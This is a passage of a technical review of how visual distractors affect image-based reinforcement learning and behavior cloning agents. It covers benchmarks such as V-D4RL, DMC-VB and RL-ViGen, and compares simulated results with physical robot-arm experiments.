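Offline reinforcement learning has a further problem, which Islam, Tomar and colleagues (2022) describe mathematically in *Principled Offline RL in the Presence of Rich Exogenous Information*. If the features contain only the controllable part of the scene, a critic built on them can represent every target r + γV(s′) that its training produces. Convergence guarantees for many offline algorithms depend on this property. Islam and colleagues prove that adding information about the distractor can destroy it, even when the features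 still contain everything relevant. For example, the features might record the brightness of the current video frame, but not enough to predict the brightness of the next. If the critic's estimates depend on brightness, its targets then depend on parts of the video that the features leave out.

### V-D4RL and unseen distractors

*Challenges and Opportunities in Offline Reinforcement Learning from Visual Observations* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2022) presents V-D4RL, which contains recordings of walker walk, cheetah run and humanoid walk. Most of its datasets hold 100,000 steps. For the distractor tests, Lu and colleagues trained agents on a mix of recordings of the original scene and recordings altered by the Distracting Control Suite. They scored the agents in the original scene, in scenes with the training distractor, and in scenes with new distractors of the same strength.

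The tests used two agents. DrQ+BC, which combines DrQ-v2 with behavioral cloning, learned cheetah run from a million steps by expert and medium-skilled demonstrators. Offline DV2, a version of Dreamer, learned walker walk from 100,000 steps of random actions. The table converts their scores to the usual scale of 0 to 1,000.

| Agent | Distractor strength | Altered share of data | Original scene | Training distractor | New distractor |
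|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ+BC | Low | 0% | 791 | 5 | 11 |
| | | 50% | 723 | 822 | 85 |
| | | 100% | 42 | 866 | 45 |
| | High | 0% | 791 | 1 | 5 |
| | | 50% | 667 | 825 | 11 |
| | | 100% | 4 | 861 | 9 |
| Offline DV2 | Low | 0% | 287 | 259 | 200 |
| | | 50% | 225 | 160 | 177 |
| | | 100% | 294 | 297 | 186 |
| | High | 0% | 287 | 141 | 107 |
| | | 50% | 107 | 191 | 60 |
| | | 100% | 32 | 254 | 52 |

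DrQ+BC learned as well with a distractor as without one, but its return collapsed when the distractor changed. After training only on altered recordings, it couldn't run in the original scene. Lu and colleagues describe the distractors as fixed, so each agent seems to have trained on at most two versions of the scene, making the test close to zero-shot.

Lu and colleagues conclude that Offline DV2 generalizes well to unseen distractors. This holds at low distractor strength, where the agent trained only on altered data kept 63 percent of its return. At high strength it kept 20 percent, a return of 52, which is barely above the 42 from random actions on this task. The comparison between the two agents is also imprecise, because they learned different tasks from different kinds of data.

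At high strength, Offline DV2 surprisingly performed better on new distractors when its training data contained none (107) than when half the data contained one (60). To investigate why, Lu and colleagues used the model's decoder to turn its features back into images. When the training data contained a single distractor, the images showed the wrong background but often the right pose. When it contained two, the robot's color and the background could switch partway through an episode, and the pose became confused. These are only example images, but they suggest that training on two backgrounds can be worse than training on one if the model learns them as separate environments.

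### How DMC-VB is built

Ortiz and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed DMC-VB to fill gaps in V-D4RL, whose released distractor data cover only a few combinations of robot, demonstrator and distractor. Each DMC-VB dataset holds a million steps, or 2,000 episodes for the walking and running tasks.

The locomotion tasks are the same three as in V-D4RL. In seven further tasks, a four-legged "ant" has to reach a green sphere in a maze. One maze is empty, three have a single obstacle and three have several. The reward at each step is −d/d_max, where d is the length of the shortest path to the goal and d_max is the largest such length in the maze, so returns are negative and at best close to 0.

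The demonstrators come from different stages in the training of one agent per task. The "expert" is the first saved version to reach 95 percent of the final return, and "medium" is the version at 50 percent. "Mixed" combines eight versions between 0 and 50 percent, and "random" picks actions at random. The mazes have only expert and medium data. These are the demonstrators' mean returns in the locomotion tasks:

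| Task | Expert | Medium | Mixed | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker walk | 958 | 514 | 178 | 40 |
| Cheetah run | 891 | 455 | 284 | 7 |
| Humanoid walk | 766 | 410 | 140 | 1 |

Ortiz and colleagues recorded the locomotion tasks without distractors, with static distractors and with dynamic distractors. Both kinds, made with the Distracting Control Suite's code, change the background, camera and robot color together. The backgrounds are computer-generated scenes of falling objects instead of DAVIS clips. In the mazes, the textures and colors of the walls and floor vary.

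Every image is paired with the simulator's true state, so researchers can train one agent on images and another on states from the same recordings. A second version of the maze data hides the green sphere, so the images no longer show where the ant is going.

### The main test: cloning from pixels

The first benchmark trains agents on each full dataset and scores them in the simulator over 30 episodes, with distractors that were not in the recordings. The table gives the returns of behavioral cloning with no pretraining.

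| Task | Demonstrator | From states | Pixels, no distractors | Pixels, static | Pixels, dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker walk | Expert | 960 | 948 | 932 | 913 |
| | Medium | 539 | 529 | 513 | 524 |
| Cheetah run | Expert | 890 | 861 | 493 | 329 |
| | Medium | 460 | 460 | 454 | 417 |
| Humanoid walk | Expert | 780 | 587 | 103 | 82 |
| | Medium | 416 | 406 | 288 | 238 |

On walker walk, distractors hardly matter. On humanoid walk, they cost the agent that copied the expert 86 percent of its return.

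With dynamic distractors, copying the weaker "medium" demonstrator worked better than copying the expert on both cheetah run and humanoid walk. Ortiz and colleagues suggest that this is because the medium data cover a wider range of situations. An agent that misreads an image takes a slightly wrong action and ends up in a slightly different pose. The expert rarely makes such mistakes, so its recordings contain few examples of how to recover, and one error can lead to the next. Part of the loss from distractors therefore comes from the recorded behavior rather than from the encoder's failure to filter them out.

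The walker and cheetah scores on DMC-VB are much higher than V-D4RL's results would suggest. TD3-BC, an offline algorithm closely related to DrQ+BC, scored 441 on cheetah run with new static distractors and 401 with dynamic ones after training on a mixture of expert and medium data. DrQ+BC, trained on altered recordings of a similar mixture, scored at most 87 with new distractors. The most likely reason is that DMC-VB's recordings contain many distractors instead of one. However, the backgrounds also differ, and Ortiz and colleagues let the actor's errors adjust the encoder, which they found important for good performance.

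All the DMC-VB scores are somewhat optimistic because Ortiz and colleagues tested each agent every 20,000 training steps and reported its best result. Someone without access to the simulator couldn't select an agent this way.

### Why pretraining did not help

Ortiz and colleagues also trained encoders separately, froze them and then trained the policy by cloning. These are the returns on expert data with dynamic distractors:

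| What the encoder learned first | Walker walk | Cheetah run | Humanoid walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (trained with the policy) | 913 | 329 | 82 |
| To predict the true state | 886 | 326 | 45 |
| To predict the action between two images | 883 | 250 | 61 |
| To reconstruct the image | 294 | 228 | 13 |
| General image features (DINO) | 33 | 120 | 9 |
| To predict its own next features | 33 | 13 | 2 |

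No form of pretraining beat plain behavior cloning here, and in the mazes it only lowered scores. On the expert and medium data, offline reinforcement learning did not beat cloning by more than the margin of error.

Ortiz and colleagues tested what information the encoders kept by freezing them and training new networks to recover either the image or the true state. With distractors, encoders trained by cloning or action prediction gave the worst image recovery and the best state recovery. Encoders trained by reconstruction showed the opposite pattern, as the results on world models would suggest.

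The negative result has a limited scope. The first benchmark pretrains the encoder on the same recordings that train the policy, so pretraining adds no new images, except with DINO. The recorded actions also already provide a good training signal, because they depend on the robot and not on the background video.

The test was also harsh on DINO, which expects images of 224 by 224 pixels. Ortiz and colleagues padded their 64-by-64 images to that size, so the scene filled only 8 percent of the input. DINO's low scores are therefore weak evidence against frozen features learned from photographs, which worked well for PIE-G in online learning. The last method in the table scored only 59 on walker walk even without distractors, so distraction can't be the main reason it failed.

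Islam and colleagues had reported much better results from action prediction. Their method, ACRO, predicts the first action from the current image and an image several steps later. They argue that images one step apart are too close together, because a robot hand's last action can be predicted from its joints alone, so the encoder can ignore the block the hand is about to grasp. They tested ACRO with a different video in every episode, and in a harder setting where the image shows nine robots and the agent controls only one. ACRO outperformed the other methods they tried.

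Ortiz and colleagues therefore tried gaps of up to 50 steps. Returns rose with the gap but only approached those of plain cloning. They explain that a distant image contains little information about the current action, so the task becomes cloning. The two results are compatible because Islam and colleagues used their features for offline reinforcement learning, where distractor information can interfere with the critic, while Ortiz and colleagues used theirs only for cloning. Testing ACRO's features with TD3-BC on DMC-VB would show whether this difference matters.

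### What the gap between pixels and states measures

On humanoid walk, the agent that cloned recorded behavior from images scored 82, while the state-based agent scored 780 by cloning the same behavior. The state-based score rules out too few recordings and a weak cloning method as general explanations for the low return, so the 698-point gap comes from having to learn from images.

On humanoid walk, the pixel agent trailed the state agent by 698 points with distractors and by 193 without them, so about 505 points of the gap are due to the distractors and the rest to the ordinary difficulty of working from pixels. Ortiz and colleagues call the gap without distractors minimal, which is true of walker walk and cheetah run but not of humanoid walk.

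Comparing returns with and without distractors can be misleading when agents do badly in both scenes. On cheetah run with mixed data, behavior cloning from pixels scored 126 in the plain scene and 236 with dynamic distractors, both far below the state agent's 409. The change in return alone would make the distractors look helpful.

The gap also reflects factors other than how well an encoder filters out distractors. The demonstrators chose their actions from the same states that the state-based agent receives, which makes their behavior especially easy for that agent to copy. The states also include velocities, which an image agent has to infer from three frames. Ortiz and colleagues found velocities the hardest part of the state to predict, and they think this is why state prediction did not help. More recordings might also narrow the gap, since larger datasets improved cloning on the harder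 tasks and with distractors.

### Pretraining when expert data is scarce

The second benchmark gives the agent only 20 expert episodes, 1 percent of the full dataset, along with all 2,000 episodes of mixed quality. Cloning the 20 expert episodes alone lowered returns. Adding the mixed episodes to the cloning data lowered them further, as expected when poor demonstrations outnumber good ones by 100 to 1.

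Training the encoder on the mixed data, freezing it and then cloning the 20 expert episodes worked better, and the benefit was largest with distractors. A poor demonstrator's recordings still show the robot in front of many backgrounds, so the encoder can learn from them what to ignore even though the actions aren't worth copying. Pretraining by cloning worked about as well as pretraining by action prediction.

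In the third benchmark, the encoder learns from a million steps in which an ant walks to random goals that the images don't show. The policy then learns from ten expert episodes to reach one fixed hidden goal. Pretraining helped here as well. Earlier work had found action prediction better than cloning for such data, since the ant's action can be inferred from two successive images even if its goal is invisible. In DMC-VB, however, cloning worked better. This benchmark doesn't compare scenes with and without distractors, so its results are evidence more about scarce data than about distraction.

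Returns could also be misleading in the first benchmark's mazes. The agent using the encoder trained to predict its own next features often earned reasonable returns but never reached the goal.

### Later methods and datasets

There appear to be no published DMC-VB scores for any method from 2025 or 2026. V-D4RL has been used more, but a score on it may not involve distractors. For example, *Behavior Preference Regression for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses only the V-D4RL scenes without distractors.

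Two methods from 2024 address the distractors. *SeMOPO* (2024) considers the case where the distractors in the recordings differ from those the agent meets later, and reports higher scores than Offline DV2 and DrQ+BC on walker walk and cheetah run. *Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning for Visual Distractions via Domain Adversarial Training* (Chang, 2024) extends V-D4RL's distractor data to more locomotion tasks and reports gains from adversarial training.

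More recent work uses recordings to train latent action models, which infer actions from video without action labels. Those labels made plain behavior cloning robust in DMC-VB. Without them, a model that infers actions from the change between two frames can encode background movement as part of the action. *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* (2025) argues that such models need some labels when distractors are present.

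*Segment to Focus* (2026) tests these models on a new dataset with four control-suite tasks. The dataset contains two renderings of every recorded state, one with a clean background and one with DAVIS video, both from the same camera position. The robot's behavior is identical in both versions, so any difference in return must come from how a method handles the distractors.

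## Evidence from realistic scenes and physical robots

Stone and colleagues called the original control suite a poor proxy for robots that learn from images, and hoped that their version with distractors would be a useful one. They ran their own experiments only in simulation. Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *RL-ViGen*, doubt that either the Distracting Control Suite or DMC-GB is a useful proxy. They argue that the benchmarks have too few tasks and too few kinds of visual change, and that the images don't look enough like real scenes. They also worry that if researchers keep comparing methods on these benchmarks, they will develop methods that work well on little else.

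Some tasks in the suite, such as catching a ball or swinging up a pole, involve no locomotion, so Yuan and colleagues are wrong to describe the tasks as solely locomotion. A more defensible objection is that every task shows a single robot from the outside, usually near the center of the picture, with little else in the scene.

### Driving, navigation and manipulation

To test existing methods more widely, Yuan and colleagues put eight of them into one code framework. They trained each agent in one fixed scene and scored it zero-shot in altered ones, with five seeds per task. They plot the scores and describe the rankings in words:

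| Task type | What changes in the test | Best method | Notable failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor navigation | Colors and lighting of a scanned building | PIE-G | SGQN |
| Driving | Rain, wet roads and lighting | SRM | PIE-G in the dark, SGQN |
| Robot hand | Colors, textures, video and moving light | PIE-G | CURL and the base agent, VRL3 |
| Robot hand | Position, angle and field of view of the camera | SGQN | Nearly all the others when the change is large |
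| Tabletop arm | Colors, lighting and video | PIE-G, by a small margin | SRM with moving video |
| Four-legged robots | Lighting and object colors | No clear leader | SGQN when the robot blends in with its surroundings |

SGQN's results are the best evidence for the objection. Its high score on video_hard came from training the critic to rely on a small share of the pixels, which in the control suite lie mostly on the robot. In the driving and navigation tasks, the camera shows the agent's own view, so the robot isn't visible and the useful pixels are spread across the road or the room. SGQN's lead on DMC-GB therefore seems to depend partly on the useful pixels being concentrated on a visible robot, which isn't the case in many other tasks. However, SGQN also performed best under large camera changes on the robot hand, so its advantage isn't limited to DMC-GB.

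Yuan and colleagues attribute PIE-G's weakness in the dark to its encoder's training on ImageNet photographs, which contain plenty of fine detail, unlike a road at night.

DrQ kept some of its performance in the driving test even though it uses only weak augmentation. Yuan and colleagues suggest that its policy had collapsed and produced similar actions regardless of the image. If so, this is the same problem that Zhang and colleagues found in their MuJoCo tasks, where an agent that ignores its camera appears robust.

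Every method did badly in two further tests. In one, agents trained on highways had to drive through tunnels, roundabouts and narrow roads. In the other, Yuan and colleagues replaced the robot arm with a different model. Neither change is a distractor, because the shape of the road matters to driving and a new arm moves differently. The failures are therefore evidence that the agents generalize poorly, but they provide little evidence about distraction.

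RL-ViGen is also a simulation, and Yuan and colleagues list the lack of real-world tests as a limitation. Their results show that a ranking from DMC-GB may not hold in other simulated scenes, but they don't show which simulator's ranking would hold on a physical robot.

### The perturbations beside real distraction

The table compares the two best-known benchmarks with what a robot's camera might see in a workshop or a kitchen.

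| Feature | In the benchmarks | In a real room |
|---|---|---|
| Light from the background | The video casts no light on the robot | Windows and screens light everything near them |
| Occlusion | The robot always covers the video | People and objects can pass in front of the robot |
| Reaction to the robot | The video plays on regardless | People step aside, and objects fall when the arm hits them |
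| Link to reward | None, except by chance | Sometimes strong, for example a lamp that turns on when a part arrives |
| Body color | Materials change color at random | Paint keeps its color, and lighting tints the whole scene |
| Camera | Fixed in DMC-GB, drifting or displaced in the Distracting Control Suite | Mounts slip, and some cameras ride on the robot |
| Clutter | Only inside the video | Loose objects lie around the workspace |
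| Image quality | Sharp and free of noise | Blur, darkness, sensor noise and compression |

The first four rows describe ways in which the benchmarks are too simple. A video that plays regardless of what the agent does fits the formal definition of a distractor, but a person who steps aside for the arm does not. An encoder trained by inverse dynamics may retain information about that person, because their movement helps identify the arm's action. An encoder that learns from reward may retain information about a lamp that turns on just before the reward arrives, because the lamp helps predict the reward. Someone who walks in front of the arm hides part of what the agent needs to see. A high return on either benchmark is not evidence that an agent could handle any of these situations.

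In other respects, the benchmarks are harsher than most real rooms. In video_hard, a video replaces both the walls and the floor, a condition few robots face.

Random body colors could at best stand in for changes in lighting. On a physical arm, Pumacay found that a colored spotlight could change an object's appearance enough to affect the robot's success. But a lamp shifts all the colors in a scene in a related way and changes the shading, while the Distracting Control Suite shifts each color independently at random.

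Camera shifts are a more realistic kind of distractor, though the shifts used in benchmarks may be unrealistically large. The medium level of the Distracting Control Suite allows 18 degrees of roll, whereas the simulated manipulation tasks in *THE COLOSSEUM* turn the camera by at most 0.05 radians, or about 3 degrees, around each axis.

Neither benchmark adds loose objects to the scene. Hansen, Jangir and colleagues (2020) did in *Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation during Deployment*, which introduced PAD. They placed colored shapes in front of and behind the robot in five control-suite tasks. Which distractor hurt more, shapes or video backgrounds, depended on the task. SAC scored 815 with the shapes and 375 with a video background on cartpole swingup, but 177 with the shapes and 393 with the video on ball in cup catch. A test with video backgrounds is therefore a poor substitute for a test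 with clutter, even in the same simulator.

Fang and colleagues studied poor image quality with the Visual Degraded Control Suite, which adds rain, snow, haze, motion blur, noise, low light or image compression to the control tasks. Each kind of damage lasts five decisions on average before another replaces it. Across eight tasks, DreamerV3's mean return fell from 769 to 562. Its return on cheetah run fell from 749 to 13, which accounts for 44 percent of the total loss, while its return on walker walk fell only from 974 to 915. This DreamerV3 agent had learned from images with the background masked out, so part of the loss may come from the background being visible.

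### Real indoor scenes behind a simulated arm

*Realistic ManiSkill* places scans of real rooms behind a simulated robot arm. The simulator picks one of 88 scenes at the start of each episode, and the arm has to lift a cube above a certain height or turn a faucet handle. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* compares VIBES with other agents on these tasks, and the results differ sharply from those on the Distracting Control Suite. The margins are 95 percent confidence intervals, and the parameter counts are for the ManiSkill tasks.

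| Agent | Learned parameters | Distracting Control Suite, dynamic easy | Lift cube | Turn faucet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIBES | 3.3 million | 701 | 562 ± 69 | 757 ± 76 |
| DreamerV3, larger version | 10.5 million | 277 | 607 ± 10 | 851 ± 70 |
| DreamerV3, smaller version | 0.7 million | Not reported | 435 ± 87 | 105 ± 27 |
| HRSSM | 11.0 million | 599 | 284 ± 68 | 278 ± 78 |

DreamerV3 went from far behind VIBES to slightly ahead of it. Its lead is not statistically significant on either task (p = 0.25 for the cube and 0.11 for the faucet), so it is safe to conclude only that the large gap disappeared. The reversal between DreamerV3 and HRSSM is clearer. With about the same number of parameters, HRSSM scored more than twice as much as DreamerV3 on the Distracting Control Suite but less than half as much on both arm tasks. However, HRSSM's ManiSkill scores come from an earlier paper, so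 differences in the experiments could contribute to the reversal.

It would be easy to conclude that DreamerV3 has trouble with artificial distractors but not with real scenes. Too many other things changed between the two tests to support this:

- **Motion:** Each room stays still for a whole episode. On the dynamic easy level, the video plays, the camera drifts and the colors change.
- **Tasks:** One set has a robot arm handling objects, and the other has the six control-suite tasks.
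- **Scenes used for scoring:** The Distracting Control Suite scores use held-out videos. The arm tasks appear to draw on the same 88 rooms for training and scoring.
- **Training time:** Agents trained for 100,000 steps on the arm tasks and 500,000 on the control suite.
- **Model size:** The larger DreamerV3 has about three times as many parameters as VIBES.

DreamerV3 did much better in the real rooms than on the control suite, where it scored 277. Model size can't explain that difference, because both results came from the larger version. It could explain how DreamerV3 kept up with VIBES in the real rooms, since the smaller version scored only 105 on the faucet, against 757 for VIBES. A DreamerV3 agent with about 3 million parameters would make a fairer comparison.

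Motion seems the most likely cause of the reversal. In *StarWM*'s tests, DreamerV3 also scored lower on average when video clips played in order than when their frames were shuffled. The rooms look realistic, but nothing in them moves, so in that respect they are less like a real workplace than a clip of people walking past. Running DreamerV3 on the arm tasks with moving backgrounds would separate the effect of the pictures' content from the effect of motion.

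The VIBES paper also tests whether the agents' features still encode which room a frame shows. The experimenters used six trained agents of each type and encoded 5,000 frames from 50 episodes with each agent. For each frame, they then found the five frames from other episodes with the most similar features and counted how many showed the same room.

| Agent | Same room, lift cube | Same room, turn faucet |
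|---|---|---|
| VIBES | 8.0% | 5.6% |
| DreamerV3, larger version | 40.9% | 41.0% |
| No dependence on the room | About 1.1% | About 1.1% |

DreamerV3's result is more extreme than 41 percent suggests, because many frames had no possible match. If each episode draws its room independently and evenly from the 88, the chance that at least one of the other 49 episodes shows the same room is

1 − (87/88)⁴⁹ ≈ 0.43.

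An encoder that sorted frames entirely by room would score only about 43 percent on average. DreamerV3 comes close to that limit, while VIBES retains much less information about the room.

Yet DreamerV3 controlled the arm at least as well. An agent can evidently succeed without discarding the background if its features can represent both the room and the task. A good return therefore doesn't prove that the encoder filters out distractors. Testing both agents in new rooms would show whether DreamerV3's reliance on the room hurts its performance.

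### PAD on a table with a patterned cloth

Hansen, Jangir and colleagues also tested PAD on a physical Kinova arm. The agents learned in simulation to reach for a red disc or to push a cube onto it. They then controlled the real arm using images from an uncalibrated camera. During the test, PAD adapted by predicting the robot's actions from successive images.

The table gives the percentage of successful attempts out of 25 in three settings: a scene that roughly matched the simulation, a patterned tablecloth, and moving disco lights.

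| Task and setting | SAC | SAC with domain randomization | SAC with action prediction | PAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach, plain | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Reach, cloth | 48 | 80 | 56 | 80 |
| Reach, disco lights | 72 | 76 | 88 | 92 |
| Push, plain | 88 | 88 | 92 | 100 |
| Push, cloth | 60 | 64 | 64 | 88 |
| Push, disco lights | 60 | 68 | 72 | 84 |

The agents lost far less performance here than RAD loses on video_hard. Even plain SAC succeeded in about half or more of its attempts in every setting. The two tests differ too much to compare the numbers directly, but the robot results show that an agent trained in one simulated scene doesn't always collapse when its surroundings change.

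The cloth added both a pattern and much more friction, so the pushing results don't isolate the effect of the pattern. Reaching doesn't involve sliding a cube, yet SAC still fell from 100 to 48 percent on that task, so the pattern seems to have caused much of the decline. The still cloth also reduced SAC's reaching performance more than the moving lights did.

Unlike a video background, the disco lights fall on the arm, the table and the cube. PAD was best or tied for best in every setting, with its clearest leads in the pushing tests. But each attempt counts for 4 percentage points, so many of the smaller differences amount to only one or two attempts.

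These experiments also allow a rough comparison of how methods rank on the control suite and on a robot. On the control suite with video backgrounds, domain randomization lowered SAC's score in five of eight tasks. On the robot, it never lowered the success rate, and it increased success at reaching over the cloth from 48 to 80 percent. The robot agents also had to transfer from simulation to reality, the problem domain randomization was designed to solve. PAD came first in seven of the eight video tests, so its lead carried over to the robot better than the order of the other methods did.

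### A UR5 arm with videos on a screen

*MaDi* (Grooten, Tomilin and colleagues, 2024) used DMC-GB's videos to test agents on a physical robot. The robot was a UR5 industrial arm with a camera mounted on its tip, and the task was to move the camera toward a red circle on a monitor. The agents learned on the robot with a plain background. Each run had 100,000 steps of 40 milliseconds, or about 67 minutes of movement. In the test, the monitor played five of the benchmark's videos behind the circle.

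The table shows the average reward per step over the last tenth of each episode, when the camera should have reached the target. Each method had five runs.

| Method | Plain background | Video background | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 1.38 | 0.32 | 23% |
| RAD | 1.32 | 0.24 | 18% |
| SVEA | 1.18 | 0.47 | 40% |
| MaDi | 1.95 | 0.74 | 38% |

The video cut every method's reward by at least 60 percent, so natural video can badly disrupt a physical robot too. SAC and RAD rarely completed the task. MaDi often reached the target or came close, though it moved more slowly than in training.

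MaDi earned the most reward with video, but it kept about the same share of its plain-scene reward as SVEA did. Its advantage therefore reflects better control in the plain scene as much as greater resistance to distraction. SVEA's plain-scene score is also imprecise, with a standard error of 0.37.

On video_easy, the same four methods averaged 863 (MaDi), 845 (SVEA), 698 (RAD) and 563 (SAC) over six tasks. MaDi and SVEA also placed first and second on the robot. SAC scored higher than RAD there, but the two scores are too close to rank them. This is some evidence that DMC-GB can be used to rank methods for a physical robot, though it comes from one robot task and four methods. The distractions in the robot test also came from the benchmark, so the results show more about moving from a simulated robot to a real one than about natural distractions.

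The robot test has two features that the simulated version lacks. Because the camera rides on the arm, every movement shifts the video across the image, and the agent therefore partly controls how the distractor looks. The reward also comes from the camera image. In simplified form, it is

r = (c / hw) Σ mᵢwᵢ,

where mᵢ is 1 if pixel i is red and 0 otherwise, wᵢ is larger near the center of the image, h and w are the image's height and width, and c is a constant. A red object in a video would count just like the target. Unless the five clips contained no red, a small part of the reward in the test could have come from the distractor.

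### Blur and darkness on a Piper arm

Fang and colleagues used a much larger controller, π0.5, a model with 3 billion parameters that controls robots from images and written instructions. They fine-tuned it on 193 demonstrations with a Piper arm. It received images from one fixed camera and one on the wrist. They then compared its success with and without ACO-MoE first repairing both images. The table shows successes out of 20, as judged by an operator.

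| Condition | Cube into box, no repair | Cube into box, repaired | Cup onto coaster, no repair | Cup onto coaster, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Motion blur | 1 | 19 | 2 | 16 |
| Dim room with added noise | 0 | 18 | 0 | 15 |

When the images were blurred, a policy that had always succeeded on clean ones failed almost every time. Both benchmarks leave out this kind of image degradation, so testing on them would not have revealed the weakness.

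Software added the blur to the live images, however, and it was severe. At the strength in the table, the suite's formula smears each point over a line of 17 pixels in an image 64 pixels high. If the robot images follow the stated scaling, the smear covers about a quarter of the image's height. Its direction also changes at random from frame to frame, while real motion blur follows the movement of the camera or the object. The fall from 20 successes to 1 therefore doesn't measure how often ordinary motion blur would cause failures.

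Most other kinds of image damage had little effect on the policy. Fang and colleagues measured how far the policy's predicted joint positions differed from the demonstrations. At full strength, rain, snow, haze, noise and compression changed this error by no more than 8 percent, while blur raised it by 134 percent and low light by 117 percent. If a benchmark added every missing kind of image damage with equal weight, most of its tests would cover conditions that this policy already tolerates.

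In the dim-room test, Fang and colleagues turned down the lights and then added noise by software. When software also produced the darkness, at 0.9 on a scale of 0 to 1, the policy without repair still succeeded in at least 8 of 10 attempts. The noise was about equally strong in both cases, with a standard deviation of 12.5 levels in the dim room and 13.5 in the software version, so the simulated darkness was much easier for the policy than the real dim room. The room may have been darker, or a real camera may lose detail in low light in ways that the software doesn't copy.

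The repaired scores only measure how ACO-MoE handles a familiar problem, because it had trained on the same kind of software blur, applied to the robot's own demonstrations. On the robot, it repaired the whole image without masking out the background. Most of its success on video_hard came from the mask, so these trials don't show whether that success would carry over to a physical robot.

### Do simulated losses predict real ones?

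Two research projects have applied matching perturbations in simulation and on a physical arm. Both use robots that learned from demonstrations, and neither uses the control suite. Their results can show whether simulated tests can predict how a physical robot handles these perturbations, but not whether the distractor benchmarks do so.

Pumacay et al. built physical copies of four simulated tasks with 3D-printed objects, then trained the PerAct model separately in simulation and on the real arm. They tested each version under the perturbations in its own environment, with three runs of ten episodes. The mean R² between simulated and real scores was 0.614, where 1 means a straight line through the simulated scores predicts the real ones perfectly and 0 means it predicts nothing.

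| Perturbation | R² between simulated and real success |
|---|---|
| Background texture, loose objects, table color, light color | 0.74 to 0.94 |
| Color, texture and size of the receiving object | 0.74 to 0.94 |
| Color of the handled object, table texture, camera position | 0.46 to 0.52 |

These figures don't isolate the effect of a perturbation, though they look encouraging for backgrounds and clutter. Each R² compares results across tasks under one perturbation. If inserting a peg were harder than sliding a block, both in simulation and in reality, R² would be high even for a perturbation that had no effect.

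The differences in success rate are more informative. The simulated and real models' success rates differed by less than 5 percent under changes to the light color, table color, table texture and loose objects. This was true of table texture even though its R² was moderate.

The camera result also has limited relevance to the agents in the distractor benchmarks. PerAct builds a three-dimensional grid of the scene from depth measurements, which makes it fairly insensitive to the camera's position. An agent that sees only flat images might behave differently.

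Another experiment used real scenes of a workbench, a dining table and a study table, each with natural counterparts to several simulated perturbations. For one sliding task, R² was 0.75 for loose objects combined with a change in object size, and 0.83 when lighting and table texture also changed.

Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum V2*, made a similar comparison with a newer simulator. They tested one policy, called ACT, on five tasks in seven conditions, with 20 physical trials for each of the 35 combinations. The simulated success rates only roughly matched the real ones, with an R² of 0.49. The best-fitting line was

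simulated success = 0.86 × real success + 15.1,

with both rates in percent. A real success rate of 50 percent thus corresponds to about 58 percent in simulation.

For robustness, the share of its success that a policy keeps under perturbation matters more than the success rate itself. When Morgan and colleagues divided each success rate by the rate without perturbations, the simulated and real results differed by 12.3 percentage points on average, which they regard as good agreement. This is close enough to distinguish a collapse from a mild loss, but less useful for comparing moderate losses, because visual changes lowered ACT's success by only about 29 percent on average in the full set of simulated single-arm tasks.

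Some of the mismatch may be due to chance. With 20 trials and a true success rate of 50 percent, the measured rate differs from the true one by about 9 points on average. More trials per condition would show how much of the 12.3 points comes from the simulator.

The 35 combinations also provide less evidence about vision than it might seem, because only 20 of them change colors or lighting. Of the other 15, five have no perturbation, five change the size of an object, and five remove the written instruction, which ACT appears to ignore.

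The control suite's ranking of perturbations by how much they hurt performance seems a poor guide for robot arms that handle objects. In Stone and colleagues' zero-shot tests on the suite, agents tolerated color changes best and new backgrounds worst. On the physical arm in *THE COLOSSEUM*, changing the color of the handled object cut success by 82.6 percent. When Xie and colleagues tested a physical robot, a new table texture did more harm than a new background. The difference could come from the tasks as much as from the simulator, because the color of a cube may help a robot find it, while the cheetah is the only thing moving in its scene.

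Both projects introduced the perturbations only after training, and their matched physical tests didn't include moving video. Their results support using simulation to find severe weaknesses before a robot is built or deployed. The UR5 experiment remains the closest physical comparison for agents that learn by trial and error in front of moving backgrounds.
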